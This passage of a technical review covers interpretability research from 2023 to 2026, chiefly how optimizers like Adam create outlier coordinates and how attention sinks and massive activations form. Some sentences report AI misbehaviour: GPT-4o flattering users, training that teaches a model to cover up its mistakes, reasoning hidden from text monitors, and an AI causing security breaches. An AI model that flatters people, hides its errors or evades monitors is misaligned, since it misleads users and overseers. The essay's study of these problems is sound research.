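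Some internal statistics arguably still belong under the narrow definition, because they can be evidence for a mechanism. The share of attention that BERT's separator tokens receive is only an average, but Clark and colleagues used it to argue that many heads perform a no-op. Wortsman and colleagues found that queries and keys grow longer without becoming more closely aligned, which partly explains why logits grow. One could object that this explains how training fails, whereas Sharkey and colleagues are concerned with the mechanisms behind capabilities. The boundary is not sharp, but it seems sensible to treat the measurement as ordinary engineering and to judge each explanation by whether it is about what the network computes.

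People also have reasons to prefer one definition over the other. Potts wrote for a meeting organized by Anthropic and the interpretability startup Goodfire and wanted to persuade sceptics that the field was useful, so a long list of successes helped the argument. A safety researcher who wants to publish freely has an incentive to keep the list of capability gains short. Whichever definition people choose, they should apply it to both safety benefits and capability gains. For example, someone who credits interpretability with every safety monitor that reads activations cannot exclude the maximum logit on the grounds that it explains nothing.

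### Positions in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, some researchers were calling for interpretability research to improve models, which others had feared would speed up AI progress. Potts urged the field to "book some more concrete wins when it comes to improving models" and to rely less on AI safety as its purpose. Besides H3, Potts's examples of past successes included register tokens, which are extra blank tokens that improved vision transformers, and a 2013 study in which Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new way to trace a model's decisions.

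Potts was much less positive about interpretability's value for safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing later-stage training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. As far as the public knew, no analysis of the model's internals had warned of the problem or suggested the fix. If both of Potts's assessments were right, interpretability had by then done more for capabilities than for safety, as some participants in the 2023 debate had expected.

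The large laboratories have since moved towards practical uses. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks over the past year. The team now tries to solve specific problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure its progress empirically. Bushnaq feared that researchers would understand a model well enough to write one by hand. Reaching that level of understanding will take longer if fewer people pursue it, but tools built for practical problems are likely to reach model developers sooner.

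Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, and now gives more weight to research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what a model writes may no longer be enough to catch bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

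Lindsey also wants interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training and to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people intend. This brings interpretability researchers into the training process, where engineers already watch logits and gradient norms. The researchers are looking for different problems, since a run with a smooth loss curve can still teach a model to cover up its mistakes. Lindsey does not list cheaper or more stable training among the team's aims.

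OpenAI's stated purpose is less clear-cut. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced that four outside organizations would examine the company's models and safeguards. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who are to use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

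"Debugging" could mean fixing anything from a model that lies to a training run that diverges. OpenAI seems to have been more worried about behaviour. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The possible price shows how much a leading developer might pay to understand its models better, but not how much of that value would come from safety.

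A project from September 2026 shows why interpretability research is hard to separate from work on capabilities. According to Ai2, Goodfire used Ai2's openly available training data and tools to study preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how this stage would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in capability.

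The test proposed in 2023 would probably class such a fix as pure safety work, because it reduces the unwanted behaviour and leaves general ability unchanged. But if the developer's only other choice was to drop the whole training stage, or to use a cruder fix that made the model worse, then interpretability preserved capabilities that would otherwise have been lost. Nanda had expected something like this in the 2023 post, which described interpretability-assisted training from human feedback as a technique that could easily improve both capabilities and alignment. Nanda still considered it important to try, partly to find out whether training against what the tools reveal would break the tools and make a model's failures harder to see.

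## Why outliers sit on particular coordinates: the optimizer explanation, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, three researchers at Anthropic asked why outliers in the residual stream fall on single coordinates, and suspected that the optimizer was the cause. Two years later, a group led from Korea University drew on their idea to train a language model with almost no outliers. This is a clearer example of interpretability research leading to a training method than H3, the usual example in the 2023 debate.

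### Why no coordinate should be special

A layer reads the residual stream by multiplying a token's vector x by a matrix A. It writes to the stream by adding By, where y is the result of the layer's own computation and B is another matrix. Suppose someone rotates the whole stream, so that every x becomes Rx. A rotation R keeps all lengths and angles, and its transpose Rᵀ reverses it. Replacing every A with ARᵀ and every B with RB then cancels the change:

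(ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax

Rx + (RB)y = R(x + By)

Each layer computes exactly what it did before and the model makes the same predictions, although every number in the stream is different. In theory, then, the coordinates are arbitrary. If training picked feature directions without regard to the coordinates, a large feature would be spread across all of them. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 60 would add only about 1.7 (60/√1,280) to a typical coordinate.

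The outliers that Dettmers and colleagues found in 2022 sat on particular coordinates. A model has a privileged basis when some coordinate directions behave differently from random directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried to find which part of the model or its training caused this difference.

### The Anthropic experiments

They took a language model with 200 million parameters and counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6, the threshold Dettmers had used, in 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280.

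Since any such threshold is arbitrary, Elhage and colleagues also used a more general test, based on kurtosis. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are distributed almost like samples from a bell curve, and a sum of bell curves is another bell curve. If the model represents every feature by a random direction, the entries of a token's vector should therefore have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a bell curve. The measured values were far higher, but they fell to almost exactly 3, as expected, when the team applied a random rotation to the same vectors. A kurtosis above 3 indicates a privileged basis, though a value of 3 does not rule one out.

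LayerNorm seemed the likely cause, because it is the one notable operation in a transformer's forward pass that depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues trained a model whose normalization did not subtract the mean and used one gain for all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

The team next tested Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein's speculation that models keep features of different sizes on separate coordinates to avoid rounding errors. The team rotated the trained model's matrices at random, which changed the loss of about 3.02 nats by less than a different random seed would.

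Rounding could still matter during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing, so all layers worked in one set of coordinates while the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and each write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared coordinates.

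Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3. In the shared-rotation model, the outliers had moved to the coordinates in which the layers computed, where they were as strong as before. With independent rotations, they nearly vanished in those coordinates too. Outliers evidently build up when many layers use the same coordinates, and they are not necessary for learning.

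That left Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had reached it by elimination and could have missed another mechanism. They mentioned further experiments that could settle the question but chose not to run them.

### Adam with two weights

An example with two weights, a and b, shows how Adam depends on the coordinates. If the loss is 3a + b, the gradient is (3, 1). Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by −3η and −η. On its first step, Adam divides each component of the gradient by its own size, so it moves both weights by −η.

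We can also describe the same two weights in axes turned by 45 degrees, u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2. The loss is unchanged, but its gradient in the new axes is (2.83, −1.41). Adam's step again doesn't depend on the sizes of these components, so it changes u by −η and v by +η. In the original axes, this step changes a by −1.41η and leaves b unchanged.

| First step | Change in a | Change in b |
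|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, original axes | −3η | −η |
| Gradient descent, turned axes | −3η | −η |
| Adam, original axes | −η | −η |
| Adam, turned axes | −1.41η | 0 |

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) traces Adam's dependence on the choice of coordinates to its squaring of gradients, since squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first. If the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, Adam's update changes in the same way, but this fails for a general rotation. It holds for gradient descent, and also for Muon and an older optimizer called Shampoo, which both work on whole matrices.

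Singh also showed the effect in attention heads, whose logits stay the same when the queries and keys rotate together. Two copies of a transformer that differed only by such a rotation stayed equivalent when trained with gradient descent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step. By the end of training with Adam, their combined query-key matrices differed by 56%.

None of this explains why Adam concentrates large values in a few coordinates. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) proposes a partial mechanism for the first token, based on small transformers and a simplified model. Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, so as the gradient on that token's vector shrinks, the steps stay about the same size and the vector keeps growing.

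### Training without Adam, and with a rotated Adam

The most direct test was to train the same model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Two researchers did this in 2024 with a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They published the result in a forum post and named the Anthropic study as their main motivation. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD plus momentum. They considered this conclusive, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differed in more than how the optimizers treated coordinates.

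Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, came closer to isolating the cause. Working mainly at Huawei, they designed OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's rescaling but carries it out in other coordinates. At each step it

1. multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation Q;
2. updates Adam's two running averages and computes the step from the rotated gradient;
3. multiplies the step by Qᵀ to undo the rotation, and applies it to the weights.

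The optimizer comparison used GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Unless the table lists a different setup, the models used single-gain normalization and a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than 1.

| Training setup | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the average of gradients) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
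| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam, separate gain for each coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |

The fifth row is the best evidence that Adam's choice of coordinates causes outliers, because OrthoAdam learned about as well as Adam in the same number of steps without producing any. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the full set of changes reduced kurtosis at the first token from 1,657 to 3.1 without raising perplexity, and the model performed almost as well after its weights were rounded to 4 bits.

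The argument about rotations explains only one of the last two rows. Separate gains scale each coordinate differently, so it makes sense that they can bring the outliers back. But the ordinary softmax does not single out any coordinate of the residual stream, so the argument does not explain why OrthoAdam fails with it. In a small Llama-style model, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam alone barely changed kurtosis away from the first token (170 to 169.5). Kurtosis fell to 6.9 only when the new softmax was used as well. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary cause of outliers, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

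It is hard to judge how much they drew on Anthropic's 2023 study. They followed a similar process of elimination, testing a single-gain normalization before turning to the optimizer. But they discuss the study in only one sentence, where they credit it with ruling out numerical precision and do not mention that Anthropic had already suspected Adam.

It is also unclear whether rotating Adam is always harmless. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the weights, although certain structured rotations preserved or improved its performance. The rotated models at Anthropic differ because their rotations acted on activations, and Adam still worked in each layer's own coordinates.

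### How architecture and optimizer interact

Before 2023, the leading explanation for outliers was architectural. Kovaleva and colleagues had located BERT's outliers in LayerNorm's gains and offsets. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested both the architectural and optimizer explanations and found each partly right.

Their kurtosis has a different scale. They compute each coordinate's RMS over many tokens and then measure how unequal these values are. The result is 1 if all coordinates have the same RMS, and it equals the number of coordinates if only one coordinate is nonzero.

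Bobby He and colleagues repeated Anthropic's normalization test and also found that simpler forms of normalization do not prevent outliers. They then removed the normalization layers. Their "Outlier Protected" block shrinks what each layer adds to the residual stream. It also normalizes the queries and keys, because training without some control on the attention logits led to entropy collapse. With 1.2 billion parameters, the model reached a perplexity of 13.9, the same as a standard pre-norm model. With 7 billion, its kurtosis stayed under 10, compared with more than 600 for the pre-norm model, even though both used Adam.

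For the optimizer, they tried SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates. SOAP derives these coordinates from the gradients and updates them during training. The table gives the average kurtosis in models with 125 million parameters.

| | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm block | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Outlier Protected block | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Changing the optimizer reduced kurtosis 12-fold, changing the architecture reduced it 5-fold, and changing both reduced it about 50-fold. SOAP also lowered perplexity in both architectures, from 15.40 to 14.80 in one and from 14.96 to 14.71 in the other.

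He and colleagues offer an identity that helps explain why both matter. Scale the activations so that their average square is 1. Let d be the number of coordinates, K the kurtosis, and Cᵢⱼ the average over tokens of coordinate i times coordinate j. Then

d·K + Σ Cᵢⱼ² (over all i ≠ j) = average of (x·x′)² over all pairs of tokens x and x′

The right side is large when the vectors of different tokens resemble each other, which happens in some layers of deep transformers. The left side must then be large too, either because K is large or because the coordinates are correlated. Suppose all tokens have the same vector, with four coordinates, and the right side is 16. If the vector is (2, 0, 0, 0), K is 4 and its term supplies all 16. If the vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), which is a rotation of the first, K is only 1 and its term supplies 4, while correlations between coordinates supply the remaining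 12.

On this reading, the architecture affects how alike the tokens become, and the optimizer affects whether that similarity produces an outlier or a pattern spread over many coordinates. He et al. found that kurtosis rose and fell with the similarity between tokens during training with Adam, and that this link depended on the type of optimizer. They acknowledge that their argument is not rigorous, because the identity does not determine which of its two terms will grow. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) proves that, over a small step, kurtosis grows no faster with SOAP than with an optimizer like Adam that scales each weight separately.

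The identity also helps reconcile the findings of He and colleagues with those of Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who had concluded that LayerNorm was not responsible for the outliers. Elhage and colleagues removed only the parts of LayerNorm that treat coordinates differently and kept the normalization itself. Their test shows that outliers can sit on particular coordinates even when LayerNorm treats all coordinates alike, but not that they would grow as large without normalization.

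He and colleagues discuss the Anthropic study in detail, including where they disagree with it, and compare their SOAP result with its random rotations. But their aim was to make models easier to quantize, and they came to study the optimizer partly through their own experiments with learning rates and Adam's ε. A larger ε makes Adam less adaptive. It also reduced outliers in most of their models, but slowed learning considerably at 7 billion parameters.

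### A model trained on a trillion tokens

SOAP and Shampoo require a lot of computation. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured Shampoo's training speed at 75.5% of Adam's. Muon trained at 97.9% of Adam's speed and needed a third less memory. For each weight matrix, Muon sets all the singular values of the averaged gradient to about 1. These values measure the gradient's strength in different directions. Muon does not give each weight a step size based on that weight's own past gradients.

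Park and colleagues found that replacing Adam with Muon reduced outliers but did not eliminate them. They trained a series of models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. One reason it stayed high was that they had left the embedding layer to Adam to save computation, as many users of Muon do. When they trained the embeddings with Muon too, excess kurtosis fell to 361, but outliers remained.

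So they also replaced the separate gains in each normalization layer with a single gain, and added a learned matrix after the embedding layer to spread any outliers from there across all coordinates. Adding only one of these changes to Muon left excess kurtosis at 67 or 703, depending on the change, while adding both brought it to 0.04. It stayed low throughout a longer run on a trillion tokens. After rounding to 4 bits, the model from that run averaged 35.7 on ten tests, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model of the same size.

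These results agree with those of Kaul and colleagues. A method that removes only one source of special coordinates can fail because another remains. Elhage and colleagues had seen the reverse case, in which Adam produced outliers in a model without separate gains.

This remedy draws on the Anthropic study more than the other two do. Park and colleagues took the term "privileged bases" from it and based their explanation of outliers on that study, the 2024 SGD comparison, and the work of He and colleagues. They chose Muon to remove such bases, but Muon already existed as a way to train faster, and other teams were adopting it for that reason. McClendon and colleagues instead trace the design to a 2023 quantization study, in which Ahmadian and colleagues found that outliers depend on training conditions rather than on model size alone. Park and colleagues do not cite that study.

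As the idea spread, some writers presented it less cautiously than in 2023. *S2D* (2026), which describes another method for making models easier to quantize, states as fact that large outliers are preventable artifacts of AdamW. Guda, by contrast, pointed out in a 2026 forum post that Elhage and colleagues had not given a full explanation.

### Which coordinates win, and how large they grow

If the coordinates are arbitrary to begin with, chance should decide which ones become outliers. McClendon and colleagues confirmed this by comparing models that differed only in their random seed. They looked for the three largest coordinates at the attention-sink token in three versions of Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters:

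| Version | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three versions have none in common. Within the run they followed most closely, the winners were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

Adam also helps keep these coordinates large. McClendon and colleagues measured how strongly training pushed up the weights that write to them, as a fraction of the weights' size. The push from the raw gradient was about 0.0001, far below the weight decay coefficient of 0.01, so weight decay should have removed the outliers. After Adam's rescaling, which amplifies small but persistent gradients, the push was stronger than the decay.

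Weight decay in turn limits the growth. The team took a 51-million-parameter model near its peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. The typical size of the activations kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. The effect on the largest activation was less clear, and at a constant learning rate that activation only levelled off.

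In runs with different decay coefficients λ, the peak size m of the largest activation was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling the weight decay halved the peak. McClendon and colleagues explain this as a balance. If the push on the weights weakens in proportion to 1/m, then as a fraction of their size it weakens in proportion to 1/m². Growth stops when this fraction equals the decay coefficient:

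c/m² = λ, so m = √(c/λ)

They inferred the 1/m from the measured peaks, so the exponent is not a successful prediction. But a push of that form would also make the weights grow with the square root of time before the peak, and they did. The model does not cover the decline after the peak, when the weights kept growing while the activation shrank. The team could not explain why.

One experiment seems to favour an architectural explanation, or at least to suggest that models need massive activations. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, split the residual stream into one part for intermediate work and a protected part from which the model reads its answer. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, massive activations still formed in the protected part, on fixed coordinates at the first token. They should have disappeared if they were just a side effect of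 using one stream for both jobs. Vemula concludes that they probably serve a function.

That function does not have to depend on a single coordinate. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient reaching the sink token depended on the overall size of the token's vector, regardless of which coordinate was missing. The model from Park and colleagues still had attention sinks but no massive activations. Its sink heads spread the queries and keys over many coordinates, while those of the Adam-trained model concentrated them in a few.

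## Explaining attention sinks and massive activations, 2023 to 2026

Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur together, on the same token, so the model from Park and colleagues was an exception. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers worked out step by step how ordinary models produce both, and proposed several explanations for why training leads to them. They also found ways to produce either one without the other. The research that gave attention sinks their name began as an effort to save memory.

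### Keeping the first four tokens

A language model generating text caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits its size, but *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can badly degrade the model's predictions. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens. When the cache held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40.

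The opening words of a book contain little information about a passage 60,000 tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was only 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their content.

This happens because softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, all the others share the remaining 10%. When the first token leaves the cache, the weights on the other tokens become ten times larger. The head had been adding almost nothing to the residual stream, but now it adds a mixture of recent tokens at full strength. The same thing happens in many other heads at once.

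Without the first tokens, perplexity rose from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B but only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B. Both models recovered almost completely when a single opening token was kept, while Llama-2-7B needed about four. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models spread the sink over several tokens because their training texts did not all start with the same one. When they trained a 160-million-parameter model on texts that all began with the same extra learned token, keeping that token was enough.

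The StreamingLLM method keeps the first four tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. It let existing models process texts of four million tokens without retraining, up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the window for each new token. It does not restore access to text that has left the window.

### Massive activations as constants

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream of models with attention sinks. They counted an activation as massive if its magnitude was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When Llama-2-7B processed a short sentence, the stream held about 40,000 activations after each layer, and at most four were massive. The largest was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2.

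In Llama-2-7B, all the massive activations were at coordinates 1415 and 2533. They occurred on the first token and on the first period or line break. In Llama-2-13B and GPT-2, they occurred only on the first token. In some other models, they also occurred on commas and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations differ from the outlier dimensions that Dettmers and colleagues defined in 2022, which are large at many tokens. Using that definition, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of which held a massive activation. The two may still be related, since one of the massive coordinates in Llama-2-13B also has an unusually large normalization weight that is essential to the model.

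To find out what massive activations do, the team changed them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tests.

| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
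| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. The models therefore depend on the massive values, but not to store information about the particular text. These values work like a bias, the constant b in y = wx + b.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues then found that, in the attention layers, the tokens with massive activations contributed nearly the same vector to every later token, whatever the text. If heads need this constant, a designer can supply it directly. The team trained a small GPT-2 in which each head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. This model performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations, whereas a GPT-2 with an added sink token still had them. The team left the effect on training stability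 to future work and cited Wortsman and colleagues on that subject.

### How a model builds a sink

Two studies from New York University in 2026 filled in most of the steps: Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, and Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*

The process starts with a side effect of the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so an attention head returns its own value vector unmixed. Every other token gets an average of several vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter. Peng and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which all value vectors have length 1 and any two have an average cosine similarity of c. If a token attends to the others with weights pᵢ, the expected squared length of the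 head's output is

c + (1 − c) Σ pᵢ²

The first token attends only to itself, with weight 1, so the length is 1. For a token that attends evenly to 64 tokens, with c = 0.25, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75/64, or about 0.26, so the length is about 0.51. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average length of the first attention layer's output fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 about 64 tokens later.

Peng and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which another group stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens. The token became a sink, but it did not when the group only made its vector longer.

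An early feed-forward layer then turns this small difference into an enormous one. The feed-forward layers in most current models multiply two linear functions of the same input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that at the massive coordinates of Llama-2-7B, the output of this layer is roughly

λ (s·x)²

where x is the token's normalized vector, s is a direction of length 1, and λ is a large constant. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so x has a length of about 64. If x points in a random direction, (s·x)² is typically around 1, but if x points exactly along s, it is 4,096. The massive coordinates have almost the same s and differ mainly in λ. That is why they become large together and in nearly fixed ratios, and why so few tokens are affected.

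Nearly any token develops massive activations if it comes first. The team tried every item in the vocabularies of seven models as the first token, and in each model over 98% of them developed massive activations. Periods and line breaks develop them in a similar way, because early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves. In Llama-2-7B, the second feed-forward layer writes the massive values, which stay in the residual stream until a layer near the end cancels them by writing almost exactly the opposite values.

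Normalization makes the first token's vector almost the same in every text. The two massive activations in Llama-2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the vector an RMS of about 46. Dividing by the RMS reduces these two entries to about 55 and −33 and an ordinary activation of 0.2 to about 0.004, which leaves very little information about the original word.

The head computes the first token's key from this vector, so the key is also nearly constant, and training can align a head's queries with it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that in Llama-3-8B, the first token's key was much shorter than the others, but the angle between it and the queries was so small that its logits were still the largest. Because sinks depend on this angle rather than the key's length, they can survive QK normalization, as they do in the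 Qwen3 models.

The first token's value vector is also unusually short, so a head that puts most of its attention weight there adds very little to the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues had measured the same combination of large weights and short vectors at BERT's separator tokens.

Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first 64 tokens gave, on average, more than 30% of their attention to the first token. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink on normal text and 91% had one on random tokens. No head had a sink when the text was a single repeated token, because all the copies then have the same vector, including the massive activations, and the attention is divided among them.

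### Why training produces them

The most common explanation for sinks is that softmax forces attention weights to sum to 1. The best evidence for this comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained small Llama-style models in which sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. When they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to 1, no sinks formed in models with up to 1 billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the same explanation, for tasks in which the model must react to a trigger.

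The softmax rule explains where surplus attention goes but not why so many heads have a surplus. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that idle heads protect the model from over-mixing. Attention averages information across tokens, and if dozens of layers do this, the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. As an exaggerated example, if each of 32 layers halved the difference between two tokens, less than one four-billionth of it would remain. If most heads were idle and each layer removed only 1%, about 72% would remain. In a real model, Barbero and colleagues slightly changed the second token's input, followed the disturbance through the layers, and found that it affected the other tokens less when the model had a sink. The risk of over-mixing is greatest in deep models with long texts.

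Neither explanation requires activation values in the thousands, since normalization removes most of their effect on what the next layer computes. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) looked for the cause of these large values in the backward pass.

Gradients flow back along the same attention weights that carried the values forward. If token t attends to token s with weight aₜₛ, and gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t, then

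gradient at the value vector of s = Σ aₜₛ gₜ (over all tokens t from s onwards)

If each token in a 2,048-token text gives half of its attention to the first, the weights on the first token add up to about 1,024, while those on any other token add up to about 0.5 on average. The size of the first token's gradient depends on how closely the individual gradients align, since unrelated ones partly cancel. Chen, Lin and Yao found that in several open models and some of their own, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. They call this a gradient sink.

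Massive activations can reduce this gradient because normalization scales it by 1/RMS. Raising a token's RMS from 1 to 46 cuts the gradient to about 1/46 of its size. If massive activations grow for this reason, weakening the gradient in some other way should shrink them without removing the sinks.

To test this, Chen, Lin and Yao trained models with a modification called V-scale, which replaces each value vector v with

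v · |v|² / (|v|² + C)

where C is a learned constant for each head. A vector with |v|² = 9C keeps 90% of its length, while one with |v|² = C/9 keeps only 10%. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most, and it weakens their gradients too. In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The massive activations became much smaller and the sinks remained.

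V-scale also changes the values themselves, which could have caused the result, so the team trained another model that kept the ordinary values and applied V-scale only to the gradients. Massive activations shrank in much the same way. This is strong evidence that the gradient helps cause them, at least in Llama-style models without mixture-of-experts layers, the only kind the team tested. Consistent with this, Kim, Shin and Park later found in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) that a gate on the attention output weakens both the sink and its gradient.

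McClendon and colleagues point out that the mathematics behind the gradient explanation sets only a minimum size for massive activations. It cannot explain why they stop growing, which the team attributes to weight decay. They also question the focus on single activations, since removing the largest one changed the sink token's RMS by only about 5% in their test. When they enlarged the largest coordinate partway through training, further training removed 73% of the resulting excess in RMS. It removed 71% when they produced the same excess by enlarging the top 16 coordinates together. Training seems to control the overall size of the token's vector, regardless of which coordinates contribute to it.

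These explanations are mostly compatible because they cover different things. The softmax rule explains why idle heads need a sink, over-mixing explains why being idle can be useful, and gradient sinks explain why the activations on the sink token become so large. Gu co-authored both the softmax and the over-mixing studies.

### Separating sinks from massive activations

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested how much attention sinks and massive activations depend on each other by training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

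| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard pre-norm model) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, a bounded function of each entry, instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads with 8 entries per query and key instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
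| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three normalization changes removed most of the massive activations without removing the sinks or worsening perplexity. Massive activations are therefore one way to make a sink token recognizable, but not the only one. With DynamicTanh, heads used the first token as a sink more often than in the standard model.

Small heads had few sinks, probably because queries and keys with only 8 entries make it hard to separate the sink's key from the others. But shrinking the heads made the model worse.

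The last row shows the opposite case, with far fewer sinks but a largest activation ten times the usual size. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short contexts. Heads with sinks tend to attend to nearby tokens, and the sink lets them ignore distant ones.

Two of the explanations have trouble accounting for this result. If sinks prevent over-mixing, training on long contexts should make them more common. If massive activations are a response to gradients at the sink, fewer sinks should mean smaller activations. However, Gu and colleagues' measure of sinks was computed over the first 64 tokens of a text. A model never trained to predict tokens before position 1,024 might use a sink only later in the text, where this measure would not detect it.

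*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes the overlap between attention sinks and massive activations as a by-product of design choices, not a necessity. Vemula concluded that massive activations probably serve a function. The gradient explanation could reconcile these views. In a standard pre-norm model, massive activations protect earlier layers from a large gradient, but a different design may not need that protection.

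### Where the 2026 accounts conflict

The studies disagree about where massive activations begin. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one layer in each model. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's representation looks ordinary until layer 7. There, the normalization before the feed-forward layer amplifies it more than other tokens' representations, and the feed-forward layer then makes it hundreds of times larger. Peng and colleagues instead describe a circuit that spans the first two attention layers and the feed-forward layers after them.

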